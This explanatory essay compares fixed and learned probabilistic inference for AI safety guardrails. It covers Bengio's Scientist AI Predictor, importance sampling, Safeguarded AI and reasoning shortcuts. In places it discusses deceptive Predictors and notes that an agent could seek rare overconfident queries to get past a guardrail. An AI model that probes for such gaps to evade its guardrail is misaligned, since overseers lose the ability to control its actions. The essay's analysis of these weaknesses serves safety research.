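Bengio and colleagues claim that more computation always brings the answer closer to the correct probability. The objective has a single best solution, and simulated data never run out, so only computation limits the result. By contrast, they say, the accuracy of networks that imitate human answers depends on how much data exists.

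Like the guarantee for Metropolis-Hastings, this one holds in the limit. "Always" is too strong for a finite run, because a quantity can get worse before it converges. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that error rates need not fall steadily with finite data or computation. The guarantee also depends on training reaching the best solution, which may not happen even if that solution exists.

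Contradictory evidence is an exception. If the evidence has probability zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. An engine that enumerates would stop with a division error, but a network would still return a number. Bengio and colleagues would screen out inconsistent questions for this reason.

Missed modes are a more serious problem. The 2025 paper compares training to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, who can't be sure of having found them all without checking every point on the map. The water example shows how such a failure can look like success. Suppose the network produces "absent" almost every time and has learned Z = 0.0495. The loss for "absent" is then practically zero. If the probability of "present" has fallen to one in a million, sampling it once would give a loss of about 148 and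 a large correction, but the network would sample it only about once per million draws. Until then, the training loss stays near zero, while the network's answer is practically zero instead of 0.161.

A programmer could force the training to include "present", but in a large space of theories nobody knows which ones to include. Bengio and colleagues suggest including every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that any theory the training misses is at least one that humans have missed too. They also hope that the network will generalise from the modes it has visited to others, which a simple random walk cannot do. Both ideas should help, but neither would show whether a mode is still missing.

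A network can also find a mode but get its shape slightly wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting doubt computational uncertainty, because more computation reduces it without more real data. They propose estimating it and using a stricter safety threshold when it is large.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that, when their 2025 paper appeared, researchers had tried GFlowNet-type methods only on specialised theories short enough for a network much smaller than frontier models to generate. They further concede that although people could read the theories, the network's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies on quick intuitions that are hard to put into words. Users could ask for more detailed explanations, but they could not follow the calculation behind a direct answer as they could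 with an engine that enumerates.

### Direct answers and averaged answers

The 2026 version centres on a network called the Predictor, which takes a question and some context in natural language and returns a probability. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X is true". Most text enters the data as a record of who said what, and the Predictor estimates the truth of each claim as a latent variable.

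The Predictor can answer directly, in one pass through the network. It can also average over latent statements that might explain the evidence. For this, a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant statements, and the system samples their truth values using the Predictor's own probabilities. If z₁ to z_K are the sampled sets of truth values, the answer to question y in context x is roughly

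( Q(y given x, z₁) + … + Q(y given x, z_K) ) / K

where Q is the Predictor's direct answer. Suppose that one sensor reading was positive and someone asks for the probability that a second reading of the same batch will be positive too. A direct answer might be 0.25. The Explainer could propose the statement "the batch is contaminated". If the Predictor gives this the correct probability of 0.161, about 16 of 100 samples will be "true". Each of those contributes 0.95 to the average and each of the others 0.05, so the answer is about 0.19. The exact posterior is 0.195, assuming that the sensor's errors on the two readings are independent.

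The averaging is a fixed calculation that anyone can read, but all the numbers in it come from the network. If the Predictor gives contamination a probability of 0.13, the averaged answer falls to 0.167, and more samples will not correct it. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as an aid to efficient computation, not an independent source of truth. Still, a reader can see which statements the answer depended on and challenge the 0.13, which a direct answer of 0.25 would not allow. Others would go further and use a fixed algorithm to correct the network's guesses against the world model.

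### The scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold, the code that calls the Predictor and decides whether to release its answers, is the part of the 2026 system that people can read in full. Bengio and colleagues require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would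 raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.8. That is far more than a threshold of 0.7, which allows roughly a doubling of the odds, so the scaffold would withhold the answer.

Auditors can confirm that the scaffold applies this rule correctly, but they can't check the 30% by reading the code, because it comes from the network. If the network underestimated the harm, the error would pass through even a correct scaffold.

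### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues also consider whether training could produce a Predictor whose errors add up to something harmful. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail, compared with never answering, raises the log-odds of a specified harm under the exact posterior by more than a chosen limit.

The argument sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band. At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of being in the band times the dangerous share within it. No share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of being in the various bands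 sum to 1, so

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The derivation is sound, so the result depends on whether the two terms are small.

To argue that R_shell is small, Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that serious harm to 100 users requires wrong safety judgements on 100 conversational turns per user. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is the weak point of the example, because a single flaw in how a Predictor identifies harmful conversations could cause thousands of errors at once. If one Predictor in 1,000 had such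 a flaw and it was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 0.001. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so any concentration on the dangerous Predictors would be accidental. This is plausible for deliberate deception, the paper's main concern, but it applies less to a shared misunderstanding of harm, which can arise without any reward. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice, and Bengio and colleagues note that experiments could refute a claim that R_shell is small but could not by themselves confirm it.

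The 2026 paper leaves the following outside its guarantees:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- corrections for finite data and finite computation in the accuracy results
- whether the exact posterior itself recognises the relevant dangers
- a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to steer the posterior
- misuse, adversarial queries and instructions hidden in the input
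- AI agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting
- knowledge inside the network that it cannot express in words

The first two matter most for inference. If the network miscalculates one probability and the guardrail therefore lets one harmful action through, the bound does not cover that error.

### Questions unlike the training questions

The main objection to learned inference is that a network may be accurate on questions similar to its training set and wrong on others. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe a network's direct answers as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution". If nobody can check the answer, nobody will see the error. This objection does not apply to Metropolis-Hastings, because the proof for it involves no training set.

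They reply first that every question has a training target, because the posterior depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset. They therefore treat generalisation to new queries as an optimisation problem, in which more computation reduces the error. They also require training to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm. This approach improves on learning from observed outcomes, but training can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and the network still has to generalise to the rest.

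The second reply is that a network that has learned what many sentences mean can interpret sentences about things nobody has observed, much as language models already do. Bengio (2025) argued this in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he named the risk that the meaning of latent variables drifts during training. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and suggested tests that compare the meanings with those in an ordinary language model.

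The third reply is that the system should be cautious when its answers are uncertain. In the talk, Bengio said that, with enough data and computation, the system may fail to report information it has, but its confident answers can be trusted. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, which depends on a calculation rather than on what happens later. In the water example, anyone can work out that the posterior lies between 0.15 and 0.17. For a large world model, the answer is also definite, but the calculation may require more computation than anyone has.

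In the formal version, cases in which the Predictor is confident and the posterior is not become vanishingly rare. For example, the Predictor might put the chance of harm below 5% when the posterior puts it above 10%. The proof assumes that, as training continues, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it receives in use. Anyone who raises the objection doubts this assumption, so the proof cannot persuade them. Bengio and colleagues also accept that finite training may leave overconfident answers to some rare queries. If one query in 10,000 got such an answer, a guardrail handling a million queries a day would give about 100 of them daily. An agent looking for a way past the guardrail could seek out these queries, and adversarial queries are outside the paper's scope.

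They would handle the remaining errors by adding safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. Setting a margin requires estimating the error, which is hardest for questions unlike those in training, and they leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

Experiments could settle some of this, but the 2026 paper reports none. LawZero calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" in the accompanying press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The proposed tests include checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations, and searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. A full test would be expensive because the design requires training the Predictor from scratch on specially prepared data, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning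 an existing language model on such data could provide some evidence. In 2026, LawZero researchers published experiments on whether existing language models can detect random disturbances to their internal activations, which might reveal to a model that it is being trained. Those experiments did not measure how closely a trained network matches a posterior.

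## The case for learned guesses corrected by a fixed algorithm

A network that puts the probability of contamination at 0.13 instead of 0.161 is wrong, but it can still be a good source of guesses. As a compromise between fixed and learned inference, the network can propose states of the world, and a fixed algorithm can check each proposal against the world model, then weight or reject it. The system approaches the posterior faster with a good network than with a poor one, but in the limit it reaches the same answer with either.

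Metropolis-Hastings can use a network to propose guesses because the acceptance ratio corrects for asymmetric proposals. Much of the research instead uses importance sampling, which keeps every guess and corrects with weights.

### How weights cancel the network's errors

Let q(x) be the probability that the network proposes state x, and let f(x) again be the state's score (prior times likelihood). The engine gives each proposed state the importance weight

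w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

After n proposals, its answer to a yes-or-no query is

[ w(x₁)h(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ) ] / [ w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) ]

where h(x) is 1 if the answer is yes in state x and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this the self-normalised estimate, because the engine divides by the total weight instead of by P(E).

The network's bias cancels because a state that it proposes too often gets a proportionally smaller weight. In the long run, state x makes up a share q(x) of the proposals and contributes f(x) / q(x) each time, so it contributes f(x) per proposal on average, whatever q(x) is. The scores of all the states sum to P(E), so the denominator tends to n times P(E), and the numerator tends to n times the sum of the scores of the "yes" states. The ratio of numerator to denominator therefore tends to the posterior probability.

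For the network that proposes "present" 13% of the time, the weights are 0.0095 / 0.13 = 0.073 for "present" and 0.0495 / 0.87 = 0.057 for "absent". Among 1,000 proposals, about 130 are "present", with a total weight of 9.5, and 870 are "absent", with a total weight of 49.5. The estimated probability of "present" is therefore 9.5 / 59, or 0.161. The correction works because f comes from the world model, not the network. Scientist AI has no separate f for correcting its sampled explanations, so a mistaken 0.13 stays in the average.

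### Possibilities the network does not propose

The cancellation fails if q(x) is zero for a state to which the world model gives nonzero probability. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) assumes that this does not happen. If a network never proposes "present", the engine gives it probability 0 however long it runs. In general, the engine converges to the posterior that would be correct if the missing states were impossible.

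Proposing a value with a tiny probability satisfies the mathematical condition, but in practice it may be no better than never proposing it. Suppose the network that has collapsed onto "absent" proposes "present" once in a million draws. Each "present" then has a weight of 9,500, against 0.05 for each "absent". In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 draws, "present" never comes up and its estimated probability is 0. If it comes up once, the estimate is 0.995. Even a million draws have a 37% chance of containing no "present", and it takes about 100 million to reduce the typical error to 0.014.

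Most networks give every option on their list some probability, so an exact zero usually means the option was never on the list. When a language model writes the hypotheses, it risks leaving out the right one. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built ROTE, which predicts what a person or robot will do next. A language model writes Python programs that might explain the behaviour so far. A fixed calculation then weights each program by its prior and by how well it predicts the observed actions, and the forecast is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. In a grid world and a simulated household, ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives. But a program that the language model never writes gets no weight, even if it is the true one, and the weights of the others still add up to 1.

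A simple safeguard is to draw a tenth of the guesses from the prior and the rest from the network, and to use the combined probability as q(x). The prior covers everything the posterior covers. "Present" then comes up at least once in 1,000 draws on average, whatever the network does, and its weight is at most 9.5. This fixes the water example, but in a large program nearly all guesses from the prior contradict the evidence, so they guarantee coverage without adding much accuracy.

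### Inference compilation

Researchers had already trained proposal networks for particular programs when *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) introduced a method for probabilistic programs in general. The method turns every observation in the program into a random choice, so that each run produces a simulated case. A network trained on these cases learns to predict each unknown from the evidence and the choices already made, an approach called amortised inference.

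When real evidence arrives, the engine runs the program with the network's guesses. To correct for them, it weights each run by the likelihood of the evidence, multiplied by the ratio of prior to proposal probability at every choice.

Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to the proposal, which is the average of ln(posterior / proposal) over states drawn from the posterior, measured in nats. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and infinite if the proposal rules out a state the posterior allows, so training strongly penalises missing possibilities. However, Le and colleagues weight the divergence for each piece of evidence by how often the program generates it, so unusual evidence has little influence on the network.

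Le and colleagues tested the method on Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots. They wrote programs that generate Captchas in seven styles by choosing letters, fonts and noise. After training on about 16 million simulated images, the system read 91% to 99.9% of new simulated images, depending on the style, in under 0.1 seconds each. In their implementation, an earlier method that ran MCMC afresh each time took minutes per image.

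The system at first read fewer than 10% of real images from Wikipedia and Facebook. After several rounds of changes to the programs, including their priors for font size and noise, it read 81% of the Wikipedia images and 42% of the Facebook images. The weights compare guesses with the program, so they can't compensate for a program that draws the wrong sort of image. Le and colleagues advise making the program too broad rather than too narrow if it must be wrong.

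*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) already treats the method as textbook material. Later work focused on the network, as in *Attention for Inference Compilation* (2019), or on learning the inference algorithm itself, as in *Meta-Learning an Inference Algorithm for Probabilistic Programs* (2021). Language models then removed the need to train a proposal network for each problem, at least where the unknown is text or code.

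### Language models as proposals

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) treats writing under constraints as an inference problem. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extends this to checks that are too slow to run on every possible next word, such as executing unfinished code. The prior is the probability that the language model would write text x, the likelihood is a score for how well x passes the checks, and the posterior is proportional to their product.

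Programmers often enforce a grammar by blocking illegal words at each step, which distorts the probabilities. Suppose a language model begins a database query with one table name 90% of the time and with another 10% of the time. Both names are legal, but only 1% of the model's continuations are legal after the common name, compared with 90% after the rare one. Blocking illegal words leaves the common name at 90%. But the probability of a legal query is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with the common name and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with the rare one, so the rare name's posterior probability is 91%. To correct the distortion, each query gets an importance weight, which is the product of the total probabilities the model gave to legal words at each step. Out of ten queries, the nine with the common name have a total weight of 0.09 and the one with the rare name has a weight of 0.9, which restores the 91%.

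Applying the weights only at the end wastes computation on texts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a set of partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps.

1. Extend each particle, for example by a word or a line of code.
2. Update its weight with the legal share and with any change in its score on the slower checks.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to weight, and give them all equal weights. This copies promising texts and drops poor ones.

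Loula and colleagues compared methods on four tasks, using 10 particles. The base models were versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for the Python task. Scores are accuracies except on the molecule task, where the score is a standard measure of drug-likeness between 0 and 1.

| Task | Language model alone | Illegal words blocked | Weights and checks at the end | Sequential Monte Carlo |
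|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a block-stacking goal in a formal language | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Write Python for data science | 0.213 | not used | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Turn a question into a database query | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| Generate drug-like molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.404 | 0.577 |

In three of the four tasks, the small models outperformed models more than eight times larger. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token (a word or part of one). In most tasks, sequential Monte Carlo needed only a tenth as many particles as weighting at the end to do as well or better.

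Most of the improvement came from the slower checks and resampling, while correcting the distortion from blocked words helped only modestly. The checks were unusually informative. The one for block-stacking simulated a correct plan and tested whether the result matched the proposed goal, and the one for Python ran the unfinished code on the task's test case. The scores are therefore good evidence for the method on questions where such a check exists, but little evidence for it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

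Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to the posterior, using one representative problem per task. Their estimate includes an unknown constant that is the same for every method, so it can rank the methods but can't show how far a method using 10 particles remains from the posterior. By this estimate, the methods that used weights came closer to the posterior than the one that didn't.

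### What the guarantee costs

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that importance sampling needs roughly e^L samples, where L is the KL divergence from posterior to proposal in nats. In large problems, far fewer samples usually fail and far more usually suffice. This means about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and about 485 million at 20 nats.

Small errors can add up to such figures. If a network proposes a probability of 0.13 where the posterior is 0.161, the divergence is only 0.004 nats. But the divergences of independent unknowns add up, so if each sample has to guess the state of 2,500 such batches together, the total is 10 nats, and with 5,000 batches it is 20. An engine could avoid this by treating independent batches separately, but in most interesting world models the unknowns depend on one another.

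The formula is approximate because the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to proposal varies from state to state. In the case of 2,500 batches, this variation makes the required number of samples uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction. The formula can also be badly wrong if a network rarely proposes an important state. The collapsed network that proposes "present" once in a million draws has a divergence of only 1.8 nats, so the formula gives about 6 samples, but reaching a typical error of 0.014 took 100 million.

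An older approach estimates the sample size from the variance of the weights, which is more sensitive than the divergence to rare, very large weights. For the collapsed network it gives about 26,000 samples, which is still too few but a clearer warning. In other cases its estimate is too high. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider 100 coin flips where the proposal gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the target gives it 0.7. Their formulas imply about 3,700 samples from the divergence and 2.8 million from the variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives necessary sample sizes from both quantities. Which one applies depends on the weights and on the queries the engine must answer.

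Accuracy can also improve slowly beyond the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the error bound from Chatterjee and Diaconis shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight.

Estimating a rare event's probability to within, say, 10% of its value takes even more samples. The relevant divergence is then from the posterior restricted to the event to the proposal. If the posterior probability of some harm is one in a million, even a perfect proposal for the whole posterior needs more than a million samples, because it draws the harm only about once per million. A guardrail would need a second proposal that oversamples the harm, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

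Resampling reduces the computation required if errors can be detected early, in partial guesses. If the decisive evidence applies only to the finished guess, sequential Monte Carlo cannot use it to discard bad guesses until the end, and the computation required is again exponential.

### ARIA's programme and the search for proofs

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme that divides the work in a similar way. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the original plan, which has the same three components as guaranteed safe AI. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the safety specification for a domain such as an electricity grid. Another AI system would search for a proof that a controller keeps the probability of harm below a set bound, and would write the proof as a certificate, a record detailed enough for a simple program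 to check. The system that searches can remain a black box, because a false proof should fail the check whatever produced it.

Version 2.0 of the plan, from May 2026, is by Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, she keeps this division and assigns the search to AI, "while the checker stays small and trusted". When a written proof can't be obtained, she suggests training a network to serve as the certificate. An example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable. Finding such a function for a power grid may be very hard, but checking one is much easier.

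ARIA has nevertheless changed much of the 2024 plan:

- It cancelled the part of the programme that would have fine-tuned AI models to use its tools, and moved the £18 million to the tools themselves. In the interview ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money.
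- It dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned first to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.
- It gave up its hope of quickly building international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such safeguards. Ammann considers timely agreement less likely than before and aims to make society more resilient instead.

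These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, and none implies that the technical approach failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence about whether people can model a physical domain well enough for such proofs to be useful.

A checked proof guarantees its result, while a weighted finite sample can mislead even when the weights are computed correctly. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check them. If a sound checker accepts a certificate for a bound, the bound holds in the world model, however poor the search was. If the search fails, there is no certificate, and a guardrail can refuse the action. A weighted sample always gives a number, even when the draws are poor. The collapsed network's 1,000 draws give a contamination probability of 0, although every step of the arithmetic is correct.

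An engine can sometimes prove a bound on a probability without visiting every state. Suppose it has visited only "absent", whose score is 0.0495. The unvisited states have a total prior of 0.01, and no likelihood exceeds 1, so their total score is at most 0.01. The probability of contamination is therefore at most 0.01 / 0.0595, or 0.168, and a simple program could verify this. A useful bound is much harder to get when the evidence is improbable. If P(E) is one in a billion, the engine has to keep visiting states until the remaining prior is well below one in a billion.

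## The case that the learned components decide reliability

An importance weight or a checked certificate ties an answer to the world model, but neither shows that the world model is right. Some researchers therefore think that the reliability of these systems depends mainly on their learned components. Real engines can make errors on a correct model, but these researchers are concerned with mistakes in the model itself. Those mistakes would remain even if the engine were exact, and correct answers to checkable questions may not reveal them. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) add that a guarantee covers what a user wants only if the formal description captures it and the symbols mean what the user thinks they mean.

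### Two world models that pass the same check

Suppose a second team writes its own world model for the water sensor, with a higher prior and a lower false-positive rate.

| Quantity | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of contamination | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a positive reading if contaminated | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a positive reading if clean | 0.05 | 0.0314 |
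| Probability of a positive reading | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Probability of contamination after a positive reading | 0.161 | 0.483 |

Both models predict the same share of positive readings, so an operator can't tell them apart by counting those readings. But the contamination probabilities they give after a positive reading differ by a factor of three, and an engine that enumerates computes both without error. A guardrail that stopped any batch with a contamination probability above 0.3 would let a batch with a positive reading through under the first model and stop it under the second.

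Counting for longer would not help, because the count gives one equation for three unknowns (the prior, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate). Even with the true-positive rate fixed at 0.95, any prior between 0 and 0.062 can be paired with a false-positive rate that makes the probability of a positive reading 0.059. The posterior is then 0.95 × prior / 0.059, which runs from 0 to 1 over that range, so the count is compatible with every possible answer to the question about contamination.

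The engine used the same correct algorithm for all four answers. Both checkable answers match the count, yet at least one of the uncheckable answers is badly wrong. This is a problem for the argument that an engine's record on checkable questions is evidence about uncheckable ones.

### How small errors in components spread

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose a world model has n components, each of which gives the probabilities of one unknown given the unknowns before it, as the sensor model does for a reading given the state of the water. If each learned component is within e of the true one in total variation, whatever the values of the earlier unknowns, then the error in an answer has a limit.

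1. Start from the true model and replace one component with its learned version. The unknowns before it keep their distribution, its own output shifts by at most e, and the later components process that output as before. No event's probability changes by more than e.
2. Replace the remaining components one at a time. After n replacements the true model has become the learned one, so the two joint distributions are within n × e of each other.
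3. The posterior probability of an event A given evidence E is P(A and E) / P(E). The numerator and the denominator are each wrong by at most n × e. If p is the true probability of the evidence, each error moves the posterior by at most ne/p, so the posterior is within 2ne/p of the truth.

With 20 components and e = 0.001, the error in the joint distribution is at most 0.02. The bound on the posterior's error is 0.08 if the evidence has probability 0.5, but 0.8 if it has probability 0.05, which guarantees almost nothing. The two errors in step 3 cannot both reach their maximum together, so a more careful calculation halves the bound to ne/p, though it still grows as the evidence becomes rarer.

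The water models show that evidence can greatly increase the disagreement between two models. They are 0.02 apart in total variation, so before any reading their probabilities for any event differ by at most two percentage points. After a positive reading, which has probability 0.059, they differ by 32 points, close to the 34 that the halved bound allows. After a negative reading, which is common, they differ by about 0.1 points. A guardrail usually has to reason from detailed and therefore improbable evidence, for which the bound often exceeds 1 and so places no limit on the disagreement.

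A guarantee that holds for rare evidence requires small relative errors, which is a stricter condition than a small total variation distance. If each of n components gives every probability to within 1% of its true value, the posterior odds for any yes-or-no query are correct to within a factor of 1.01^(2n). For 20 components, that factor is about 1.5, however improbable the evidence. But relative accuracy is hard to learn for unlikely outcomes. A component that assigns probability 0.001 to an outcome whose true probability is 0.0001 is off by a factor of ten, yet this error barely affects the total variation distance.

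### Learning digits from their sums

Many of the best-studied errors in learned components come from systems that train a neural network inside a reasoning program. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connected neural networks to ProbLog, a language for writing uncertain facts and logical rules. In its burglar-alarm example, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2. Either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and if she hears it, she calls. The engine converts the query "does Mary call?" into a logical formula, compiles the formula into a circuit, and evaluates the circuit by adding and multiplying. The exact answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

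DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probabilities of some facts. In its best-known task, the network receives two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the program contains the rule for adding the two digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second image 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6. The engine then computes a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that the sum is 8.

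The training data label each pair of images only with its sum, so the individual digits are latent variables. If the label is 8, training adjusts the network so that 0.72 rises. Manhaeve and colleagues found that DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary network that learned sums directly from images. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program.

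Accuracy was somewhat lower on the longer numbers, which Manhaeve and colleagues attribute to "the compounding effect of the error". Adding two three-digit numbers takes six readings, so a network that misreads 1% of digits can get up to 6% of the sums wrong, following the n × e pattern. The engine cannot detect these errors, because neither the network nor the logic program has access to the other's internal workings.

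### Correct sums from misread digits

A network can also get the sums right while it misclassifies the digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses these cases, called reasoning shortcuts. A shortcut fits the training labels as well as any solution can, but its intermediate concepts, here the digits, lack their intended meaning.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives a small example. Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every such misreading. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, which determines how it reads 4 and 3, and its reading of 3 determines its reading of 2. Marra and colleagues describe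 a task where the shortcut is even easier. If training requires only that the first two images add up to the third, the network can read every image as 0.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concluded that labels alone cannot in general identify the correct concepts. The overview presents a sharper theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), which depends on how many combinations of concepts each label rules out. In a simplified driving task, three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) form eight combinations. The label "go" is compatible with only one of them, and "stop" is compatible with the other seven. Unless every label leaves a single combination, there is a network with no error on the labels and unlimited error on the concepts, even with infinite data. The theorem assumes a network flexible enough to learn any mapping from images to concepts. It shows only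 that the bad network exists, so experiments are needed to determine whether training finds it.

### What the experiments found

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The Semantic Loss penalises a network during training if its outputs break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. In their first test, the training data covered every possible pair of digits. They trained each method repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly. Of these, 96.7% had learned a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

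These networks received both images at once, so they could, for example, label every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2. When Marconato and colleagues made the models process each digit separately, the share fell to 0% for all three methods. The original DeepProbLog task already applied one network to each image in turn, so it matches the setup where the share was 0%.

A theorem by Wang and colleagues (2023) shows why reading each digit separately works. When two images show the same digit, each possible digit gives a different sum, so a reader that consistently takes 3 for 5 turns 3 + 3 into 10, and the wrong sum reveals the mistake. The guarantee is loose, however. If the reader makes this mistake only with probability d, both 3s become 5s with probability d², so in the worst case the digit error can be about the square root of the sum error. One wrong sum in 10,000 would allow roughly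 one wrong digit in 100, up to a constant factor.

Reading the digits separately also fails if the data are incomplete. In a second test, training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Two even digits can have the same sum as two odd ones (4 + 8 and 5 + 7), so the network could exchange their meanings. Marconato and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the sums, DeepProbLog scored 85.1, the Semantic Loss 99.3 and Logic Tensor Networks 98.1. All three scored below 1 on the digits.

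They then tried three remedies, alone and together. The first trained the network to reconstruct the images from its concepts. The second, an entropy penalty, encouraged it to use all the digits equally often. The third gave it labels for some of the digits. The table gives the F1 scores for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
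| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some labelled digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and labelled digits | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough for any method, and the best combination for one method worked poorly for another. The Semantic Loss did best with reconstruction and labelled digits, at 61.5.

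The third test used real dashcam images, 21 yes-or-no concepts and four driving actions. DeepProbLog enforced traffic rules exactly, such as the rule that a car cannot stop and move forward at once. It scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Supplying concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Developers often tune such systems for the accuracy of the final predictions, which here would favour the version with the lower concept score.

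Learning the wrong concepts may not matter if people want only accurate answers to the original question, but it can cause harm when someone reuses the concepts. A car that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops for both. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the car's concepts are reused in an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance drives at pedestrians, even though its rules are correct and the engine applies them correctly. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would fail in the same way, because "pedestrian" in the proof would mean whatever the network had learned.

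### Remedies

In the 2023 experiments, training on several questions about the same digits was the one remedy that worked for every method. On a small set of digit pairs, training on sums alone gave digit scores of about 0, training on products alone gave between 37.6 and 78.1, and training on both gave 98.3 or more. The equivalent for the water sensor is to read each batch twice. If the errors on the two readings are independent, the first model predicts 115 double positives in 10,000 batches and the second predicts 280, so an operator could tell the models apart without a laboratory.

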